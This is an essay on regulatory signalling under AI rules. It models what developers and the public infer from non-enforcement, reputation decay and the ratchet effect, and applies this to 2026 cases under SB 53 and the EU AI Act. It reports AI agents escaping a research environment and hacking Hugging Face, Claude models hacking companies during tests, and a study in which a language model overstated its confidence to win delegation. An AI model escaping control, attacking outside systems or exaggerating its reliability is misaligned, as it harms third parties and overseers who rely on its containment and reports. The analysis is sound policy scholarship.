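Non-enforcement occurs when a regulator takes no action against a company that has broken an existing rule or been accused of breaking it. This is more common than the situation in Britain, where two years have passed without the law that the government promised developers. Three groups can learn from non-enforcement. Developers learn whether the regulator is tough or weak. The public often can't tell whether a rule was broken, so it learns a little about both the developer and the regulator. The regulator can learn about developers from what they do while they go unpunished.

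### What developers learn about the regulator

In the reputation model, a tough regulator always punished breaches, so a single unpunished breach showed that the regulator was weak. Real regulators can't prove every breach they know about, so suppose that a tough regulator punishes a known breach with a probability of 0.6 and a weak one never does. Developers initially think there is a 0.5 probability that the regulator is tough.

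1. A known breach goes unpunished. The probability of this was 0.4 if the regulator is tough and 1 if it is weak.
2. Developers lower their belief that it is tough to 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 0.29.
3. After a second unpunished breach, the belief falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 1), or 0.14.

As before, a developer gains 6 from a breach and loses 20 if punished, so it will be deterred only if the chance of punishment is at least 30%. The chance starts at 0.5 × 0.6, or exactly 30%. After one unpunished breach it falls to 17%, and the next developer can expect to gain 2.6 by breaching. After two, it falls to 8%.

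An unpunished breach reveals much less if even a tough regulator would rarely have acted. Such a regulator may hold back because the rule is ambiguous, the evidence is available only inside the company, or the fine is too small to justify a lawsuit. If a tough regulator punishes such breaches with a probability of only 0.1, one unpunished breach lowers a developer's belief that the regulator is tough from 0.50 to just 0.47. Developers therefore learn little from a regulator's inaction unless a tough regulator would probably have acted.

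Time matters for the same reason. Suppose a tough regulator that eventually punishes 60% of known breaches needs up to two years to do it:

| Time since the breach | Chance that a tough regulator would have acted by then | Belief that the regulator is tough if it hasn't acted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 20% | 0.44 |
| 1 year | 40% | 0.38 |
| 2 years | 60% | 0.29 |

A developer that copies the breach after three months without enforcement still faces a 28% chance of eventual punishment, nearly as high as at the start.

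Developers also differ in what they can observe. If a tough regulator handles half of its cases privately, with a warning letter or a quiet settlement, a rival that sees no public action should lower its belief that the regulator is tough only to 0.41. The offender also knows whether the regulator acted privately, so its belief falls to 0.29 if there was no private action either. An offender that did face private action knows that the regulator is tough, but other developers don't, so private enforcement does little to deter them.

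A breach that the regulator never discovers reveals nothing about whether the regulator would have punished it, but the offender does learn about how well the regulator detects breaches. Suppose a developer initially thinks its regulator is equally likely to have a detection rate of 60% or 10% for hidden breaches. After three hidden breaches go undiscovered, the developer should put the probability of the 60% rate at only 8%. Its rivals learn nothing, since they don't know about the breaches either.

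### How a fine changes the behaviour of others

The best evidence that companies learn from how a regulator treats others comes from water pollution. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's improved reputation among mills it had not fined, so studies that looked only at the fined mill had missed most of the benefit. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

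Shimshack and Ward measured what happens after a fine. By Bayes' rule, if a fine makes other companies think the regulator is tougher, then letting a known violation pass must make them think it is weaker. Otherwise they would expect, before knowing the outcome, that their estimate of its toughness would rise on average, and they should already have raised it. In the example above, there is a 30% chance that the regulator punishes a known breach, which raises the companies' belief that it is tough to 1, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the belief to 0.29. The weighted average is 0.5, the same as their initial belief.

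The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Mills have numerical pollution limits and report their discharges regularly, so a state regulator usually knows about a violation and other mills can tell what the fine was for. A frontier developer's duties are vaguer, but the few frontier developers follow one another closely, so the others would almost certainly notice a fine against one of them.

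A reputation for toughness may also wear off. In the model above, punishing once permanently establishes that a regulator is tough. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2019) offers a theory of why offending often falls after a well-publicised conviction and then recovers. In their model, an enforcer must invest resources before it can start enforcing, for example in hiring staff or learning how to catch offenders. A conviction shows everyone that the enforcer is active, so potential offenders hold back. With nobody to catch, the enforcer has less reason to continue. Potential offenders gradually come to doubt that it is still active, until offending becomes worthwhile again.

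Suppose a regulator sets up an AI enforcement team and wins a case. While the team exists, it punishes 60% of breaches, so developers comply as long as they think there is at least a 50% chance that it still exists. If there is a 20% chance each quarter that the regulator quietly reassigns the team, developers will put the chance that it still exists at 51% after three quarters and 41% after four. Deterrence therefore lasts about nine months. It ends even though the regulator hasn't let anyone off, because with no breaches to punish, developers get no evidence that the regulator is still enforcing the rules.

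The two accounts have different implications for regulators. If a regulator's toughness is a fixed trait, one severe case early on is worth the effort. If its toughness depends on staff and budgets, the regulator needs to show regularly that it still has them, perhaps by publishing how many inspections it has made.

### What the public learns

When somebody alleges a breach and nothing happens, an outsider has two things to explain. There may have been no breach, or the regulator may have let one pass. Suppose the public thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the developer committed a breach and, independently, a 0.5 chance that the regulator is tough. As before, only a tough regulator punishes, and only 60% of the time. The public sees nothing happen:

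| | Before | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, tough regulator | 25% | 12% |
| Breach, weak regulator | 25% | 29% |
| No breach, tough regulator | 25% | 29% |
| No breach, weak regulator | 25% | 29% |

The probability of a breach and the probability that the regulator is tough both fall from 0.5 to 0.41 (summing the rows before rounding). The public should think slightly better of the developer and slightly worse of the regulator.

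A company that says "the authorities looked at this and did nothing" therefore deserves a little credit, though far less than an acquittal would give it. It loses that credit if a leak later proves the breach, and the public should then lower its probability that the regulator is tough to 0.29, as the developers did. If it turns out that there was no breach, that probability returns to 0.5, because the regulator had nothing to punish.

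Two people with different starting beliefs can correctly draw opposite lessons from a regulator's silence. Somebody who is 90% sure that the regulator is tough, but undecided about the breach, should lower the probability of a breach to 0.32 and still believe that the regulator is tough. Somebody who is 90% sure of the breach, but undecided about the regulator, should lower the probability that the regulator is tough to 0.32 and still believe that there was a breach. Arguments about an unpunished AI company may rarely be resolved because each side uses the silence to revise the belief it held less firmly.

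A regulator can prevent much of this by announcing when it closes a case and why. If it closes a case without explanation, any of the four rows in the table could still apply. If it publishes a finding that the developer complied, along with the evidence, critics can check it. A weak regulator could publish such findings too, but it would risk embarrassment if the evidence didn't support them.

### Laxity as a test

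A regulator that enforces rules strictly gets developers to comply, but it learns as little from their compliance as from a delay the law requires. It might therefore be tempted to relax enforcement and see what developers do.

Suppose that when developers think nobody is watching, careful ones keep a particular rule 90% of the time and reckless ones 30%. A regulator that starts with a 0.5 probability that a developer is careful should raise it to 0.75 if the developer keeps the rule and lower it to 0.125 if it doesn't. Because 0.75 is above the running example's threshold of 0.6, the regulator would leave a developer alone if it kept the rule.

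The benefit of this test is easy to work out:

1. If the regulator learns nothing, it oversees everyone and loses 4.
2. Under the test, 60% of developers keep the rule. The regulator leaves them alone and loses 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, on average.
3. The other 40% break the rule. The regulator oversees them and loses 4.
4. Its average loss is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.1, which saves 0.9.

However, 40% of developers break the rule during the test. If each breach does harm of 5, as in the inspection game, the test causes an average harm of 2 and isn't worth running. It would be worth running if a breach did harm of less than 2.25, or if the regulator could use the result repeatedly, because the saving over three later releases would be 2.7. This calculation ignores whatever the regulator saves on inspections. Rules that exist to prevent a catastrophe are unsuitable for such a test.

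Minor rules, such as filing deadlines, are safer to relax but probably reveal less. If careful developers met a deadline 90% of the time and reckless ones 70%, meeting it would raise the regulator's belief that a developer is careful only from 0.5 to 0.56. The regulator would then oversee all developers whether or not they met the deadline, so the test would be useless.

The regulator also has to keep watching while it refrains from punishing. If it noticed only half of the breaches in the first example, the probability that a developer with an apparently clean record is careful would be 0.59, just under the threshold. Non-enforcement caused by a shortage of inspectors is a poor test because the regulator misses the behaviour it needs to learn from.

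The test fails if developers know about it. Suppose keeping the rule lowers a careful developer's payoff by 1 and a reckless one's by 3, as the promised month of testing did, while being left alone raises either's payoff by 6. If developers know that those who keep the rule may be left alone, reckless ones will imitate careful ones. In equilibrium, reckless developers keep the rule 60% of the time instead of 30%, which lowers the regulator's belief that a compliant developer is careful to exactly 0.6. The regulator leaves half of the compliant developers alone, and its average loss returns to 4. A quarter of all developers still break the rule, which adds another 1.25 to that loss, so the regulator would have done better to enforce the rule.

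Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Developers who don't recognise it as a test will think the regulator is weak, and by the first calculation a single unpunished breach could be enough to lead others to do the same. The regulator's later decisions will also reveal the test once developers notice which of them it oversees.

Regulators can more safely learn from laxity that has some other, publicly known cause. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, for example, applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them, from 2 August 2026 onwards. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, based on experience of representing AI providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had no power to fine anyone during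 that year, so the absence of fines did not harm its reputation for toughness. A developer that prepared its documentation early, when it could have waited, gave better evidence of care than one that prepared it under threat of a fine. But every company knew that enforcement was coming and that the AI Office might ask about its past conduct, so the year did not show how developers behave when they think nobody will look.

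### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53, California's law requiring developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, came weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, it treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards in case such a model acted against OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

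California took no public action in the following months. OpenAI may have been right about its framework. The attorney general may have thought it was wrong but doubted that a court would agree, since a company can plausibly dispute the meaning of an ambiguous sentence it wrote. A penalty of at most $1 million may have seemed too small to justify a first case under a new law against a company with excellent lawyers. Prosecutors often don't confirm investigations, so the state may have been asking questions in private. Or it may have been unwilling to enforce the law at all.

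Outsiders could not distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose the public thought there was a 50% chance that a breach had occurred and a 50% chance that the regulator was tough, and gave a tough regulator a 10% chance of acting publicly on a real breach of this kind within five months. Silence until July should then have lowered both 50% estimates only to 49%. The silence therefore neither vindicated OpenAI nor proved that SB 53 would go unenforced.

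The attorney general could have learned more from what OpenAI did next than the public could from the attorney general's silence. A careful company that discovers an ambiguity in its safety framework will probably clarify it, and follow the stricter reading in the meantime if that is practical. A reckless company will prefer to leave the ambiguity in place as long as it faces no penalty. A company that clarified the framework quietly in a way that weakened the requirement would fall between the two, and the regulator would have to judge whether it had always meant the weaker version.

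### From the Hugging Face attack to a subpoena

The July incident was far harder to dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that should have stayed inside a research environment attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

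By the end of July, neither California nor the EU had announced a penalty or a formal case. The European Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules, so its inaction did not show how tough it was. California could sue, but ten days is very little time to investigate hundreds of AI agents.

The regulators were also more active than they appeared. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes Commission officials who said both companies had briefed them before going public. Anthropic had just disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the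 Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a POLITICO report.

If that is accurate, OpenAI knew that summer that officials were asking questions, while most of its rivals saw only that one company's AI had hacked another company and that the first company had faced no consequences. A rival that concluded in August that California was weak would have been relying on only a few weeks of silence and a partial view of what the state was doing.

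California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September or early October (news reports differ). In a press release about the subpoena, he also said that he was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

An investigation is only slightly better evidence of toughness than silence, since a weak regulator can open one to satisfy the newspapers. If 90% of tough regulators and 60% of weak ones would investigate an incident this notorious, a developer who thought there was a 50% chance that the regulator was tough should raise that to 60% after the announcement. During October and the first half of November, the state imposed no penalty. It might have been waiting for documents, negotiating a settlement, or hoping that public interest would fade.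 The first two explanations were quite likely so soon after a subpoena, so developers had little reason to revise their beliefs further.

Bonta, meanwhile, could learn about OpenAI from how it answered. In the complaint, he says OpenAI sent him public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so. Both statements could be true if OpenAI shared a lot about one incident and very little about the rest.

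A minimal answer to a subpoena is weaker evidence of recklessness than it may seem, because lawyers advise even careful clients to volunteer as little as possible. If 60% of careful developers and 75% of reckless ones would give such an answer when a lawsuit was likely, the regulator should lower its probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 44%. If no lawsuit was likely, perhaps only 20% of careful developers would withhold the same information, compared with 60% of reckless ones, and a refusal should lower the probability from 50% to 25%.

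OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they don't amount to 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They aren't 80 examples of non-enforcement in the relevant sense either, because unless the state knew about the incidents when they happened, a developer can't infer from the lack of a penalty whether California would have punished them. The incidents do suggest that a company can have many of them without outsiders finding out, which is useful information for a reckless developer.

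The admission is also hard to interpret as evidence about OpenAI. In the earlier example, a self-reported incident was mildly good news about a developer. But OpenAI was under investigation when it told the attorney general's office, and a reckless company in that position might also have admitted to incidents that it expected the state to discover.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Bonta sued OpenAI's non-profit parent and its commercial arm. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press, he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

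The front page of the complaint gives two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a community. It doesn't list SB 53, and Bonta doesn't mention that law in the opening paragraphs. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, but it has not made SB 53 a separate claim.

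Developers can't assume from this that the state won't enforce SB 53, because there are other possible explanations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like the conduct SB 53 addresses, but the law applies to a company's published framework, and an internal policy on test environments may not be part of it. The older laws may also be easier to use, because courts have interpreted them many times. And Bonta may still be collecting evidence for an SB 53 claim, which he could try to add later.

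The size of the fine doesn't seem to explain the choice. IBTimes UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer who received a misleading statement. A court order that slowed down OpenAI's testing would probably matter more to the company than either sum.

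The lawsuit should make developers more confident, but not certain, that California is tough, because a weak regulator might also sue over a famous incident and later settle for very little. If a tough regulator would have sued with a probability of 0.6 and a weak one with a probability of 0.2, a developer who put the probability that California is tough at 0.5 should raise it to 0.75. Developers will learn more from the terms of any settlement the state accepts.

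The lawsuit also gives a better idea of how long enforcement takes. California took about four months to sue over an attack that OpenAI had admitted and newspapers around the world had reported. Five months without action on a disputed reading of a safety framework, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, was therefore never good evidence of weakness. The lawsuit doesn't show that the February allegation was correct, because it concerns experimental models in a test environment, not the release of a finished one.

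Pusateri mainly complained that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard reports that he also listed what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing a technical report and an independent one, notifying affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. His objection raises a question about non-enforcement against other labs. California had not sued Anthropic, for example, which had disclosed attacks on three companies in the same month.

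If developers and the public now know that the attorney general is willing to sue, silence about another company becomes stronger evidence that it hasn't committed a breach. Suppose an outsider is certain that the regulator is tough, thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a second company has committed a breach, and puts the chance of the regulator acting on a real breach at 0.6. Continued silence should lower the probability of a breach to 0.29, compared with 0.41 when the outsider was unsure about the regulator. But the office may be able to manage only one case of this size at a time. If that reduced the chance of it acting on a breach by the second company to 0.1, silence would lower the probability of a breach only to 0.47. For now, this lower chance of action seems more realistic, so the lack of a lawsuit is only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour.

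Bonta may have unintentionally discouraged other developers from volunteering information. OpenAI told his office about more than 80 incidents, and he included the number in his complaint. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The attorney general could reduce this effect by showing that candour brings lower penalties, for instance by giving explicit credit for it in a settlement. Otherwise, companies would have reason to keep fewer records, and the regulator would find their silence harder to interpret.

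### The EU's information requests

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, and asked additional questions of those whose models pose systemic risks. By October the Commission had contacted more than 30 AI companies about possible copyright violations and security risks, according to *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* on the Bulgarian site Таралеж.

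A letter sent to more than 30 companies is evidence of almost nothing about any one of them. The letters are better evidence about the Commission, since its staff must spend time writing them and even more time reading the replies, but a weak regulator can also send letters. Shimshack and Ward found that non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect, and a request for information isn't even a sanction, so these letters may do little to deter other developers.

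In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. This request was more selective, but it reveals little new about either company because the companies had already disclosed the incidents that prompted it. It does show what the Commission considers worth pursuing.

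Doubt about whether the AI Act applied could explain the Commission's silence up to that point, but not California's. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market, and the attacks came from models in testing. Punto Informatico also reports a Commission official's clarification that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The companies may well challenge that interpretation. Even a tough regulator might therefore have hesitated for fear of losing its first case in court, and developers would have been wrong to interpret the hesitation as weakness.

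In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. The Commission's official statement was only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

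The report makes any further delay more revealing. Before the report, few developers would have expected even a tough Commission to open a case of this kind within six months of gaining its powers. Suppose they now think the probability of proceedings by the end of January is 0.7 if the Commission is tough and 0.2 if it is weak. A developer that initially put the probability of a tough Commission at 0.5 should raise it to 0.78 if proceedings open by then. If January passes with no proceedings and no explanation, the developer should lower it to 0.27.

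A delay could still have more than one cause. The replies might be incomplete, or they might have persuaded officials that the companies had assessed the risks properly. Bloomberg also notes that formal cases could worsen tensions with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. A Commission that held back for that reason would be weak in the sense used here, however much its officials wanted to act, because a developer cares only about whether punishment will follow. But it might not stay weak. If relations improved, the same officials could reopen the file, and they would have more evidence against a developer that had taken their silence as permission.

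## Records of good behaviour and types that change

Even a reckless developer may keep a clean record for as long as it gains more from a good reputation than from a breach, so years without incident in a regulator's file don't prove that the developer is careful.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they earn trust by being consistently useful. An enemy can earn trust in the same way as a friend, then exploit that trust when the stakes are high enough. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to run a source of secret intelligence, note that in models like this trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

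Suppose a good reputation is worth 6 to a developer, because customers and partners would leave after a breach. The gain from a breach starts at 1 and doubles every year. A careful developer never breaches, and a reckless one breaches once the gain exceeds 6.

| Year | Gain from a breach | Careful developer | Reckless developer | Belief that a compliant developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
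| 1 | 1 | complies | complies | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | complies | complies | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | complies | complies | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | complies | breaches | 1 |

Three clean years have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the regulator learns nothing from them about the developer's type. A regulator that wrongly assumed that reckless developers have a one-in-two chance of a breach each year would be 0.89 confident by the end of the third year that the developer was not reckless. It would then leave the developer alone just as a breach became worthwhile.

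The three years still have some value, because the reckless developer did comply. Sobel's theory offers such compliance as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the compliance lasts only while the temptation to break the rules is small compared with the value of the developer's reputation.

### When the value of a model grows quickly

If the gain from a breach grew by 10% a year instead of doubling, it would not exceed 6 until the twentieth year. A regulator would learn no more about the developer's type from nineteen clean years than from three when the gain doubled. The nineteen years would be a better guide to the following year, though, because a developer that has just resisted a gain of 5 will probably resist 5.5. When the gain doubles every year, each new temptation is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the record is weak evidence of how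 the developer will respond to it.

The reputation may also grow in value. If it too doubled every year, from 6 to 12 and so on, the reckless developer would never breach. A reputation is worth what the developer expects to gain from it later, so it stops restraining a company that is about to run out of money, or one that expects its next model to put it so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's trust. The second case is a version of the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

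A developer that foresees the growth may wait even longer. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers when a government should use a means of deception, such as a double agent, and when to save it for a more important event, since using it risks exposing it. In the example, a developer that values next year's income at 80% of this year's would rather wait for a gain of 16, worth 12.8 today, than take 8 now. It would breach in the fourth year only if it expected the growth to stop. A developer may therefore keep a clean record longest when it expects the largest gain from a breach.

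A regulator can sometimes keep the temptation to cheat small without learning the developer's type. If a release were worth 8 to a developer that cheats, the regulator could split it into two stages worth 4 each and cancel the second after a breach in the first. A reckless developer would then comply in both stages. This works only if a review between the stages reliably finds breaches.

### Hiding how easily a developer can comply

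A record can also make a developer look less capable of complying than it is. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) start from central planning, where managers hold back because a factory that beats its target can expect a higher one next year. They call this the ratchet effect and find it in many other long relationships. In their examples, an efficient typist quickly ends up with more typing, and a regulator cuts a firm's prices once it sees how efficient the firm is.

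Suppose the law requires a set of safety tests before each release. Half of all developers are efficient and can finish the tests a month early, which earns them 2. If the regulator held an efficient developer to a stricter rule, the regulator would gain 4 and the developer would lose 3. If it held an inefficient developer to that rule, the regulator would lose 6, because a useful model would never reach the market. When the regulator can't tell the two types apart, tightening the rule would lose it 1 on average, so it tightens the rule only for developers that have shown they are efficient.

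| What an efficient developer does in year 1 | Payoff in year 1 | Payoff in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the tests early | 2 | −1, under the stricter rule | 1 |
| Drags the tests out | 0 | 2, under the old rule | 2 |

The efficient developer drags out its tests in the first year to hide its efficiency. In the second year, hiding no longer benefits it, so it finishes early. Hiding costs it 2 now and saves it 3 later, so it hides if it values next year's income at more than two thirds of this year's. Freixas and colleagues derive the same kind of comparison for their factory. If hiding costs little compared with the later savings, both kinds of factory produce the same amount. If it costs a lot compared with those savings, the productive factory reveals itself. In between, it reveals itself some of the time.

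The problem is worse when developers differ by small degrees. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) proves that with a continuous range of abilities, no first-period contract makes every firm reveal its ability. A firm working at its best pace loses almost nothing by slowing down slightly. If the regulator then mistakes it for a slightly less able firm and so demands less the next year, the firm gains more than it lost. Some firms will therefore always imitate slightly less able ones.

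A regulator can remove a developer's reason for hiding its efficiency by promising not to tighten the rule for a time. If the regulator froze the rule for two years, the efficient developer would finish early in both and get 4 instead of 2. Laffont and Tirole find that a regulator that can make this promise does best by offering the same terms in both periods and ignoring what it has learned.

In the second year of the two-year example, the regulator knows which developers could follow the stricter rule, which would be worth 4 in each case, but the freeze stops it from tightening the rule for them. If the relationship lasted three years and the freeze covered the first two, the regulator could tighten the rule in the third. An efficient developer would still finish early from the start, for a total of 3, because hiding its efficiency until the last year would earn it only 2. If the relationship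 lasted five years, a two-year freeze would be too short, because showing its efficiency at once would earn the developer only 1 in total.

The promise is hard to keep. Once the regulator knows which firms are efficient, it wants to break the promise, and Laffont and Tirole also point out that an administration can't bind its successors. A freeze is also riskier for AI than for factory output, because models may become much more dangerous before it ends. An exception for new dangers would help, but developers might fear that the regulator would use it as an excuse to break the promise. The regulator could reduce that fear by stating in advance which test results would trigger stricter rules. The trigger would then depend on the model's capabilities, not on how easily the developer had complied.

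In Freixas and colleagues' model, the planner may also get the information by offering a larger reward in the first period than it would if there were no second. In the example, a faster review worth another 1.5 in the first year would raise the payoff from finishing early from 1 to 2.5, enough to make an efficient developer reveal itself. The planner may also set terms that only productive firms can accept, and lose the output of the rest. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study an employer and a worker who are both very patient. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the employer offers the same contract to every type and never learns which type it has. If the worker is likely to be productive, the employer dismisses the unproductive type at the start.

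Until a regulator solves this problem, it should interpret a record of bare compliance with some caution. The developer may be struggling to meet the rule, or it may be able to do far more and have good reason not to show it.

### Why reputations fade

In Sobel's example the regulator sees every breach. Real inspections miss some breaches and raise some false alarms, and this tempts a developer with a good reputation to cheat a little at a time.

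Suppose an inspection gives a bad result 10% of the time if the developer has tested its model properly and 40% of the time if it has skipped tests. The regulator is 95% sure that the developer is careful and always tests properly, and thinks a reckless developer would skip tests on only one release in ten. It therefore expects a reckless developer to get bad results 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio of careful to reckless is 10 to 13, so a bad result lowers the regulator's confidence that the developer is careful only from 95% to 94%. Even if skipping tests once leads to a bad result, it does almost no damage to the developer's reputation.

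Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, model a player that either always follows a fixed rule, like the careful developer, or does whatever benefits it most, like the reckless one. The other players see only noisy signs of its behaviour. If they were sure that both types behaved the same way, a bad result wouldn't change their beliefs about its type, so the second type would have no reason to keep behaving well. It therefore cheats occasionally, and the signs of cheating accumulate. Cripps and colleagues prove that the others will eventually learn its type, unless it would have wanted to follow the rule even without a reputation to protect.

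The result depends on imperfect monitoring. If everyone saw every action, a single breach would reveal the player's type and could trigger lasting punishment, so a reputation could last forever. Most of the analysis assumes that each observer acts only once, unlike a regulator, but the paper also gives conditions under which the result holds for a long-lived observer.

The theorem doesn't say how soon a reckless developer's reputation will disappear. The answer depends on how often it cheats:

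| Share of releases on which a reckless developer skips tests | Share of inspections with a bad result | Approximate number of inspections before a belief of 0.95 falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 8 |
| Half | 25% | 28 |
| One in ten | 13% | 550 |

These figures describe the average case and assume that the regulator knows how often a reckless developer would cheat. No frontier developer releases close to 550 models under the same regulator, so a developer that cheats rarely could keep its reputation for as long as it matters. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) similarly finds that, although an informed player gradually gives up its advantage, the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite. Better inspections would reduce the number needed. If proper testing led to a bad result only 1% of the time, that number would fall from 550 to about 64.

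A reputation for honesty can also excuse failures. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task and earns a fee if the user delegates the task to it. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is. If the user trusted every report, they would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could safely overstate its confidence. Complete honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, and an agent that cares enough about the immediate fee always exaggerates.

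Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Companies may behave differently from a model in a game. But a regulator that trusted a developer's safety forecasts might likewise see an accident as an honest mistake, and a developer short of cash would have the most reason to exploit that trust.

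### When the developer changes

Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need some way to renew uncertainty about players' types, and they cite several models in which a player's type changes over time. New executives, new investors or a new competitor could change a developer's type. The regulator can then never be quite sure of its conclusions, so each year's behaviour still matters.

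Suppose the developer's type has a 25% chance each year of being replaced by a new draw from the prior of 0.5. The regulator starts with a belief of 0.75 and gets no new evidence.

1. With a probability of 0.75 the type is unchanged and last year's belief still applies. With a probability of 0.25 the belief should return to 0.5.
2. The new belief is therefore 0.75 × last year's belief + 0.25 × 0.5.
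3. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides shows that the gap between the belief and the prior shrinks by a quarter every year. After *t* years the belief is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 to the power *t*.
4. This gives 0.69 after one year, 0.64 after two, 0.605 after three and 0.58 after four.

The belief falls below the threshold of 0.6 in the fourth year, although the developer has done nothing wrong. Even a regulator that had conclusive proof that a developer was careful would want to oversee it again in the sixth year. If the yearly chance of a fresh draw were 10%, these dates would move to the ninth and sixteenth years, and if it were 50%, to the second and third.

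Old breaches count for less over time in the same way. A belief of 0.25 rises towards 0.5, but it never reaches 0.6 without new evidence, so time alone can't get a developer with a bad record out of oversight.

A regulator needs only modest evidence to maintain a 0.75 probability that a developer is careful. Each year, the evidence must be about 1.36 times as likely to come from a careful developer as from a reckless one. A favourable report from an embedded evaluator might be enough.

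The 25% is an average, and the regulator should raise it when it has reason to. A new chief executive who replaces most of the senior staff might bring a 60% chance of a fresh draw, which would lower a belief of 0.75 to 0.6. The fresh draw may also come from a worse pool. If investors rescue a failing developer because they want quick returns, and only 30% of companies with such owners are careful, the belief drops to 0.48 instead of 0.6. A share listing probably matters less than a rescue, but it also gives managers new people to please. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came while it was preparing to list its shares, so they are weaker evidence about how it would behave after the listing.

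The departure of several senior safety staff within a few months should be treated as stronger evidence that a company has changed than one retirement, particularly if they leave over a disagreement. Sometimes the company announces the change itself, as Anthropic did when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause. A regulator then has to judge whether the company's intentions have changed or only its circumstances.

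When a developer faces strong new competition, it has more to gain from cutting corners. Its good behaviour in less competitive years then becomes a poorer guide to how it will behave, even if the same people are in charge and care as much as before. Similarly, a previous model's clean test results, however recent, show little about what a new model can do.

Developers can conceal some of these events, such as an internal reorganisation that takes away a safety team's power to delay a release. A duty to report changes in ownership, senior safety staff and decision-making powers would help regulators know when to stop relying on old evidence. A company with a bad record might replace its executives just for show, so a regulator should see how the new ones behave before trusting them.

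### Weighing a record by the gain forgone

Regulators can still learn from a record if the developer has resisted large temptations. In the fourth year of the first example, a breach was worth more than a reputation, so the developer's behaviour that year fully revealed its type.

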